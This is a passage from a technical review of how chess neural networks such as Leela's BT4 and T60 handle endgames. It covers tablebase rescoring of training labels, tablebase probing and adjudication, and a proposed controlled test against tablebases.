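This model also had trouble with repetition. It drew 41% of its 100 bullet games on Lichess, and Mészáros and colleagues report that opponents could easily draw by repetition. They do not report how many of the drawn games the model had been winning. The model was much weaker than DeepMind's, with a bullet rating of 1550, so its draw rate cannot be used to estimate how often DeepMind's model would draw without its repetition check.

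### Training a network for its own play

Leela's policy head learns to imitate a search but then plays without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, addressed this mismatch by training BT4 further on games it played against itself without search. After 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its rating by about 12 to 17 points, depending on the version.

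Before this training, BT4's accuracy on forced mates fell from 99.9% for mate in one to 98.8% for two, 92.6% for three, 77.2% for four and 58.0% for five. Part of the fall is unavoidable because a longer mate requires more correct moves. But if the correct first move turns a mate in five into an average mate in four, BT4 finds that move about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mate in four and 94% for mate in three, so the first move itself gets harder to find as the mate gets longer.

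A miss in this test is not necessarily a move error, since a slower move may still win. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports 70.7% for the same network on mate in five, but on a different set of puzzles. The extra training raised accuracy on mate in four to about 81%.

The method does little for slow play in won endgames. It rewards a move according to the change in expected score:

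A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v(s) is the expected score before the move, from 0 to 1, and v(s′) is the opponent's expected score after it. In a won position rated 0.999, a quick winning move and a slow one both leave the opponent with about 0.001, so A is about 0 for both. If a move turns the win into a draw and the value head rates the draw correctly, A = 0.5 − 0.999, or about −0.5. If the value head instead gives the opponent only 0.05 in that draw, A is about −0.05, so the mistake is barely penalized.

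Miłosz and colleagues also reduce randomness when the value head is confident of the result, so that decided games finish quickly. Their example is an eight-piece endgame with a rook and knight in which one of 24 legal moves is mate. BT4's policy head assigns a probability of 68.7% to the mating move and 26.6% to a check that does not mate, and the adjustment raises the mating move to 100%. They justify this by noting that BT4 already converts decided positions well, but they do not measure this with a tablebase. If the value head is confidently wrong, as it can be in a fortress, the adjustment makes other moves less likely in the training games.

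Another of their examples is an endgame puzzle in which BT4's two most probable moves are captures that lose, and only a quiet pawn move to f5 wins. BT4's value head already rated the pawn move well above the policy head's choice. After the training, the policy head chose the pawn move too. But across the 100,000 puzzles, neither of the two versions they examined learned the right move in any of the 390 positions where BT4 had given it a probability below 5%. BT4 could easily give an unusual defensive resource, such as a rook sacrifice for stalemate, a probability that low.

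Puzzle scores are also a poor substitute for an endgame test. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version directly on puzzle solutions, which raised its accuracy to 96.8% but made it 258 rating points weaker.

### Tests against a tablebase

None of these papers reports checking a searchless transformer against a tablebase. They measure correctness against Stockfish's choices, puzzle solutions and game results, so they give no error rates for moves or values in any complete ending.

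A tablebase test would be especially informative for DeepMind's model, because it could separate the two parts of a value error without the many self-play games that Leela would need. One could run Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds per move on the same tablebase positions and compare all three values. The gap between Stockfish and the tablebase would be the inherited error, and the gap between the model and Stockfish would be the copying error. Stockfish's scores would not match the original labels exactly, because its results at a fixed time depend on the hardware.

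None of these papers traces an endgame error to features inside the network, either. The closest case, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, is a middlegame position with at least ten pieces. White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4's policy head gives this move 28.8%, but gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%.

The researchers approximated each layer of the network with thousands of simpler features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a pawn of the player's own colour. Switching off that pawn feature on g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, and removing the actual pawn raised it to 91.7%. They conclude that BT4 gave too much weight to defence. They do not establish whether the capture on g7 also wins, so BT4's preference may not be a move error.

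The researchers could apply the same method to the rook ending in which Haque's T60 network rated a draw at 0.9144. T60 is convolutional, so they would first have to check whether BT4 makes the same mistake. They traced only the policy head's choices, so they would also have to extend the method to the value head to explain why a network mistakes the draw for a win.

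## Tablebases in training and in search

Before training, Leela's developers can replace the recorded result of a self-play game with the tablebase result, a step known as rescoring. During play, the engine can probe the tables instead of estimating a position's value. A network trained on rescored games has therefore learned partly from the same tables later used to test it, and a probing engine's moves may depend more on the tables than on the network.

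### How rescoring works

The project began testing rescoring in September 2018, in a training run called test30. killrducky (2018), in *TB Rescoring*, sets out the procedure:

- Volunteers' computers play the games without tablebases and upload them, as before.
- The server goes through each game to find the first position that has five or fewer pieces, comes immediately after a capture or pawn move, and no longer allows castling. killrducky calls this a WDL entry.
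- The server gives the tablebase result to that position and to every earlier position in the game.
- It then looks for the next entry and gives that entry's result to all the positions since the previous one, and so on through the game.

The capture or pawn move matters because it resets the half-move clock to zero, and a WDL result assumes that the full fifty moves remain. MetaCPAN's *Chess::Plisco::Tablebase::Syzygy*, the manual for a Perl library, gives the same condition for looking up WDL during a search. The condition never delays a game's first entry into the tablebases, because a game can only get down to five pieces through a capture. The castling condition almost never matters, and killrducky jokingly offered 9,000 "internet points" for a self-play game in which it applied.

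Self-play games need this correction because the program plays some moves at random to add variety. In the forum thread *Stockfish don't need tablebases. Is reason this?* (Uski, 2023), Dietrich Kappe, who trains his own networks for Leela, explains that this randomness probably spoils many results and that rescoring repairs the damage near the end of the game. The project also tried removing the randomness from endgames in a small run called test53. According to Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019), test53 was clearly weaker than the run before it.

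### A blundered win

Suppose a self-play game reaches a six-piece position. White has a king on d6, a rook on a8 and a pawn on e5. Black has a king on f8, a rook on e8 and a pawn on e6. White takes the rook, Black's king recaptures, and White's king takes the pawn. White is winning with a pawn against a bare king.

Black's king goes to d8. White could win by moving the king to f7, where it covers the pawn's last three squares, but the randomly chosen move is king back to d5. Black's king returns to e7 and the position is a draw. White pushes the pawn to e6, Black's king goes to e8, and a few moves later the game ends in stalemate.

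| Position after | Entry? | Theoretical value | Label before rescoring | Label after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's rook takes on e8 | Yes | White wins | Draw | White wins |
| Black's king takes on e8 | Yes | White wins | Draw | White wins |
| White's king takes on e6 | Yes | White wins | Draw | White wins |
| Black's king goes to d8 | No | White wins | Draw | Draw |
| White's king goes to d5 | No | Draw | Draw | Draw |
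| Black's king goes to e7 | No | Draw | Draw | Draw |
| White's pawn goes to e6 | Yes | Draw | Draw | Draw |

Rescoring corrects three of the four wrong labels in the table. The fourth remains wrong because the next entry after Black's king moves to d8 is the pawn move to e6, and by then White has already given up the win.

All the positions before the rook capture, back to the first move of the game, also become wins for White. Their new label is the result the game would have had with perfect play by both sides from the five-piece position onward, not their theoretical value.

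### What rescoring leaves uncorrected

For a position s, the training target changes from the game's result to v\*(e), the theoretical value of the next entry e. The part of the value error that comes from imperfect play is then

E[v\*(e)] − v\*(s)

This is zero if s is itself an entry. Otherwise it depends on how well both sides play between s and e.

Pawnless endings therefore benefit least, because only a capture can produce a new entry. Suppose a game enters a drawn KRkb ending through a capture, and Black defends for twenty moves before losing the bishop. The first KRkb position is labeled "draw", but the positions of the next twenty moves are labeled "White wins" because the next entry is KRk. If defenders in self-play often lose the bishop, a network trained on rescored games still learns to overrate White's chances in most of the drawn positions in this ending.

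Every entry has a half-move clock of zero, and Leela's network receives the clock as an input. The network could therefore learn to give nearly exact values when the clock is zero and ordinary self-play forecasts otherwise. Sadmine and colleagues set the clock to zero in all their test positions, so they might have measured a rescored network where it is most accurate, but nobody appears to have tested this.

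Positions after the last entry keep the result of the game. This is relevant to a complaint in *Leela endgame training?*, where carldaman wrote that network 31269 played aimlessly with a queen against a bare king and took as long as possible to win. Its number marks it as a test30 network. nabildanial called the behaviour a side effect of rescoring and said Leela would start to convert such endings just before the fifty-move draw.

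The published procedure gives this explanation only limited support. Once White has a queen against a bare king, no further entry can occur unless Black captures the queen. The labels in that ending therefore come from actual play, and if White fails to mate before the fifty-move rule applies, the game still counts as a draw. Rescoring does change the labels of the positions leading up to the queen ending. These count as wins even if White never gives mate, so training does less to steer the network toward endings that it can finish. A participant in the forum thread *tablebase neural nets* makes the more general point that knowing a position is won is not the same as being able to force mate.

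killrducky's procedure leaves the policy targets as they were. In the pawn ending above, if the search had put most of its simulations on the winning king move and the random choice then picked another, the policy head would still learn the winning move. The project did try to change policy targets in test51, with a "DTZ policy boost" meant to teach Leela to finish endgames sooner. The developers later switched it off because it interacted badly with another new feature, which spent fewer simulations on obvious moves.

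### Which networks learned from rescored games

The two best-documented cases are test30, which used tables with up to five pieces, and T40.T8.610, a network that branched off from the main test40 run. T40.T8.610 was trained further with seven-piece rescoring and won the fifteenth TCEC season. But it had also moved ahead of test40's learning-rate schedule, and the developers were unsure whether it was still stronger once test40 had caught up, so its victory is weak evidence about the effect of rescoring.

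The evidence is weaker for T60, the run that produced both networks in the 2021 error counts. When crem (2019) announced the run in *End of era*, the listed changes from test40 did not include rescoring. T60 therefore probably started with whatever test40 was using, but it is unclear whether test40 used smaller tables than T40.T8.610 or none at all. In January 2023, Kappe wrote that Leela's data had been rescored "for quite some time", without naming a run. Haque (2021) describes Leela's T networks as trained by self-play, as in AlphaZero. The games did come from self-play, but rescoring may have changed the results attached to them.

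T60 was probably rescored for at least part of the run. No public statement appears to confirm this or give the tablebase piece limit. According to Kappe, AlphaZero was not rescored.

T60's value targets were also no longer pure game results. crem's list includes mixing in a fraction of the search's average value. If that fraction were a quarter, the target would be

0.75 · result + 0.25 · Q

In the example game, suppose the search's average value for White is 0.6 after White's king takes on e6. The target is then 0.15 without rescoring and 0.90 with it. The mixture reduces the effect of wrong labels, but it also pulls correct ones toward the search's estimate.

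The rescoring program later gained a "deblunder" function, which Leela Chess Zero uses to correct for the random blunders in training games. If the program changes a draw to a win but leaves the game length unchanged, the target for the moves-left head still includes all the plies played after the blunder. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*, a copy of the release notes from version 0.28 to 0.32, mentions several changes to the rescorer but no correction of this target.

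### Tablebase results in Stockfish's networks

Tablebase results have also reached Stockfish through Leela's games. In June 2021, Stockfish's developers adopted a network trained on T60 and T74 games, according to *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) from Next Chess Move, a site that tests new versions of the engine. The developers credited version 14's better evaluations partly to billions of positions evaluated by Leela, combined with billions from Stockfish. In 2023 they added more games from T60, T77 and T80, according to the site's *Dev Builds » 20230911-2037* (2023).

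The best-documented change is from December 2022. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614* (2022), Linmiao Xu describes downloading two months of T80 games and rescoring them with the six-piece tables and about 600 gigabytes of seven-piece tables, around 3% of the full seven-piece set by size. The games added about 9.5 billion positions to the training data.

Xu rescored the games after downloading them, so the rescoring does not show which labels Leela's own networks learned from. The new Stockfish network was about 5 rating points stronger in Xu's own test, with a margin of 3, but Xu had also added the new games and filtered half of the older data, so the test does not show how much rescoring helped. Game results appear to have had no weight at the start of training and a quarter of the weight by the end, so most of what the network learned would have come from position scores.

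Uski wondered whether this explained why Stockfish hardly needs tablebases during play, and compared Stockfish 15.1's neural evaluation with the older handwritten one. The neural evaluation was about 100 points stronger from endgame positions. But version 15.1 came out a few weeks before Xu's network, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of that change. Uski also gives two six-piece positions that the neural evaluation scored at 5.30 and 4.97 pawns, while the old one scored both at 1.52. Uski does not report the positions' tablebase values, which would show which evaluation was closer to the truth.

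Tablebase results may also have reached DeepMind's searchless model indirectly, through Stockfish 16, which scored its training positions. Stockfish 16 came out six months after Xu's change, and Stockfish's developers often continue training an existing network instead of starting again. If they did so here, the rescored games passed tablebase results to Stockfish's network, which then affected the scores used to train DeepMind's model.

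### Ender, a network trained only on endgames

Kappe's Ender networks rely more explicitly on tablebases. Their self-play games start from endgame positions and use six-piece tables. Kappe considered the small Ender 62 ideal for positions with twelve pieces or fewer, but found that it played very poorly with sixteen. *Ender 62 Released* (Kappe, 2018) reports a 400-game match against an ordinary Leela network called 9149, played from twelve-piece positions without tablebases. Ender 62 won 144 games, lost 94 and drew 162, a lead of about 44 rating points with a margin of error of 26.

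The larger Ender128-80 covered endings with up to sixteen pieces. To train it, Kappe collected positions that the network misjudged and made them more common in the training data (*Ender128-80 Released*). This directly targets value errors, but it also means a fair test would have to use different positions.

Ender's evaluations changed most when Kappe gave 10% of the starting positions a random half-move clock between 0 and 99. In carldaman's thread, Kappe reports that evaluations of drawn endgames then moved toward zero, and gives "0.2 instead of 2.5" as an example.

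This is probably because a high clock brings the fifty-move draw closer. From an ordinary drawn position, the attacker can keep trying for a hundred plies, during which the defender may make a mistake. With the clock at 80, the defender needs to hold out for only 20 plies, so more of these games end in the correct result. DeepMind's researchers used the same method for the last two positions of the Penrose set.

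Kappe's figures cover only drawn positions. A network that moved all its evaluations toward zero would show the same improvement while underrating wins. The result would be more convincing if evaluations of won positions had stayed high when the clock was low and fallen only when there was too little time left to win, but Kappe does not report this.

### Probing during play

Leela 0.17, released in August 2018, was the first version with tablebase support. It could read only the WDL tables, so the search could use them only for positions immediately after a capture or pawn move.

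This caused a new kind of mistake, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018). In a seven-piece position with a 99% chance of winning, Leela would give up material to reach a six-piece position that the table listed as a win, because that counted as 100%. It then had to win the new ending on its own, which could be much harder. The developers reported that games lost or drawn in this way were not rare, and considered asking the organisers of the Chess.com championship to switch Leela's tablebases off.

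That championship included the game against Pedone in which, according to muxecoid, Leela missed a win with seven pieces on the board. The same fault may have caused the miss, in which case the game is evidence of incomplete tablebase support rather than of poor judgment by the network.

DTZ tables solve this problem. Before searching, the engine looks up the position on the board and its legal moves. It can then add the DTZ to the current clock to rule out moves that would run into the fifty-move rule. In September 2018, mooskagh announced support for both kinds of table in *v0.18.0 rc1*. Version 0.18.0 still missed some tablebase wins because of a bug, which Leela Chess Zero fixed within days in 0.18.1.

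Even with DTZ, the network normally has some choice of moves. The SyzygyFastPlay setting restricts Leela Chess Zero to the winning moves with the shortest DTZ, but it is off by default. The tables then rule out only the moves that give up the win, and the network picks among the rest. This could explain why carldaman saw aimless play even with tablebases installed. If carldaman was still using version 0.17, the tables would not have helped at all, because mating a bare king with a queen involves no captures or pawn moves.

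### How an exact result spreads through the tree

A tablebase result enters the same running average as the value head's estimates, which can dilute it. Suppose White is considering a move that has had 49 simulations with an average value of 0.2. The 50th finds that Black can reply with a capture that wins according to the tablebase. The new average is

(49 × 0.2 − 1) / 50 = 0.176

The move still looks slightly favourable, although it loses by force.

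Leela has a separate rule for such cases, StickyEndgames, which is on by default. If a player has a move that ends the game in a win, the search marks the position as won for that player. If every move leads to a known draw or loss, the position takes the best of those results. Programs that build tablebases apply the same two tests as they work backward from checkmate. The manual describes the rule for finished games, but the rule presumably covers tablebase results too, since the search treats both as final. In the example, White's move would immediately count as a loss.

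A drawing reply has a weaker effect. If Black has one capture that leads to a tablebase draw and five other replies with unknown results, White's move cannot be a win. It could still be a loss, because one of the other replies might win for Black, so the search keeps averaging. As the search runs more simulations of the drawing capture, the average value of White's move falls toward zero, but a high early estimate can inflate it for a long time.

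Probing also changes the evaluation that Leela displays. The tables do not cover eight-piece positions, but many lines in the search tree of such a position may lead, through captures, to positions that they do cover. An accurate score after a long search can therefore come largely from lookups, even if the network misjudged the position at first.

### What probing adds to results

Soon after version 0.18.1 came out, Laskos (2018), in *Lc0 v18 rc2 for 2080 Syzygy implementation*, measured the benefit of tablebases in games without adjudication. The same Leela network played Stockfish 8 with and without six-piece tables, in 1,000 games each at 0.2 seconds per move. The tables added 47 rating points, which Laskos put at about three times the usual gain for an engine.

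Laskos then tested Leela against a weaker engine, Arasan. At one second per move, Leela drew 16.5% of its games with tables and 25.5% without, and lost about as often either way. Laskos took this to mean that the tables helped Leela convert won endgames. This comparison is less reliable than the first because the version without tables was also an older release, and each version played only 100 games.

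In a third test, the games started from late endgames, most of them already won for one side. Leela scored only 45.5% with tablebases, although it had scored 86.8% against the same opponent from normal openings. Laskos concluded that Leela was about 360 rating points worse in endgames. That figure exaggerates the weakness, since each engine played both sides of every position. Even a much weaker engine can win a clearly won position from the better side, which pushes both scores toward 50%.

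By 2020, the estimated benefit of tablebases was much smaller. In the forum thread started by 123, glbchess64 put it at about 10 points but did not give the games behind the estimate. Another user, Jack Lo, ran a test30 network on 100 endgame puzzles. The network solved 64 without tablebases and 68 with them, while Stockfish 10 solved 97. Either most of these puzzles start too far from tablebase positions for a lookup to help, or Leela's search does not reach the right captures.

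### How adjudication hides endgame play

Many games in engine matches end before checkmate because the program running the match decides the result. One such program, Cute Chess, offers several rules for this, which a user called Jupiter lists in Kappe's Ender 62 thread. With tablebase adjudication, the game stops as soon as it reaches a position in the tables, and the engines get the theoretical result. An engine that reaches a won KQkr ending gets the full point whether or not it could have beaten the rook, so the score doesn't reflect aimless play or errors within the tables' piece limit.

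A separate option makes Cute Chess ignore the fifty-move rule in this step, so that a cursed win counts as a win.

Other rules depend on the engines' own evaluations. Cute Chess can declare a loss when an engine's score stays below a chosen limit for several moves. If the defender in a fortress scores its position at −5 pawns, it can lose a game that it would have drawn. Another rule declares a draw when both scores stay near zero, which can cut short a long win that neither engine's score reflects yet. In both cases a value error becomes a wrong result, even if neither engine has made a move error. A network trained on these results learns the same error.

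glbchess64 describes a set of endgame matches between Leela and Stockfish that avoided these problems. The engines played without tablebases, and games ended only by mate or under the drawing rules of chess. Warren D. Smith had objected that a result showing Leela ahead in six-piece endings made no sense, because Stockfish with tablebases plays them perfectly. Both were right, but about different things: Smith meant the engine as people normally use it, and glbchess64 was testing how it plays unaided.

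### A clean test

Haque's search cannot have been probing tablebases, because DTZ probing at the root would have removed all 89 errors that remained at 1,600 simulations. The counts therefore measure the engine's own play, but they cannot show how much rescoring contributed to the network's play. Every position in the study had five pieces or fewer, so all of them fell within the range of the tables used in training if T60 used test30's limit or a higher one.

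Rescoring supplies exact labels only for the tablebase positions that occur in self-play games, which are probably a small share of all legal positions, and it doesn't label moves. To reach a low error rate across a whole ending, the network must still generalise rather than rely on memorised answers. But it may generalise much better where some labels are exact than where none are.

Measuring the difference requires a control network trained without rescoring. Test20 and test30, which ran side by side in 2018, are a poor comparison because test30 also changed the initial weights and early learning rates, and test20's training had gone wrong at the start. Training two identical networks on the same stored games, one with the original results and one with the rescored ones, would isolate the direct effect of the labels. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that training a network on existing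 games takes one to two weeks. Rescoring also affects which games the next network plays, and measuring that would require two complete self-play runs of up to half a year each.

The test should record each head's output before any search. Leela's policyhead and valuehead modes choose moves from these outputs, and the VerboseMoveStats setting prints the figures for every move. By default, the engine flattens the policy head's probabilities with a "temperature" of 1.36, which turns 90% and 10% into about 83% and 17%. This doesn't change the order of the moves, so it cannot affect a count of policy errors, but a study of the probabilities should set the temperature to 1. The tablebase path should stay empty, and adjudication should be off if the test includes complete games.

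Missing history may also affect the results. In the Ender 62 thread, evalon32 describes a benchmark with 1,000 positions per ending and reports a "significant difference" between runs with and without artificial past positions, but does not give its size. The researchers could run every position with and without them. They could also repeat the test with the clock at 0 and at 30 plies, using only positions with the same theoretical value at both. If the rescored network did much better at 0 and the control did not, the rescored network would have learned exact values mainly for positions that look like entries.

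The most important comparison is between positions just below and just above the piece limit. With a limit of five, that means five-piece and six-piece endings. Six-piece endings are probably harder for any network, so a higher error rate there proves nothing by itself. In the following hypothetical result, the control shows how much of the increase comes from the extra piece:

| Network | Error rate with five pieces | Error rate with six pieces |
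|---|---|---|
| Without rescoring | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| With rescoring | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Here rescoring halves the errors below the limit but removes only an eighth of those above it. Some benefit above the limit is expected, because rescoring gives six-piece positions the result of the first five-piece position in the game. The two sets of positions should have similar blunder potential and similar shares of wins and draws.

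For a network with seven-piece rescoring, such as T40.T8.610, the comparison would need eight-piece tables. The public eight-piece tables cover only positions with a pair of opposing pawns on the same file, so the seven-piece positions should also have such a pair.
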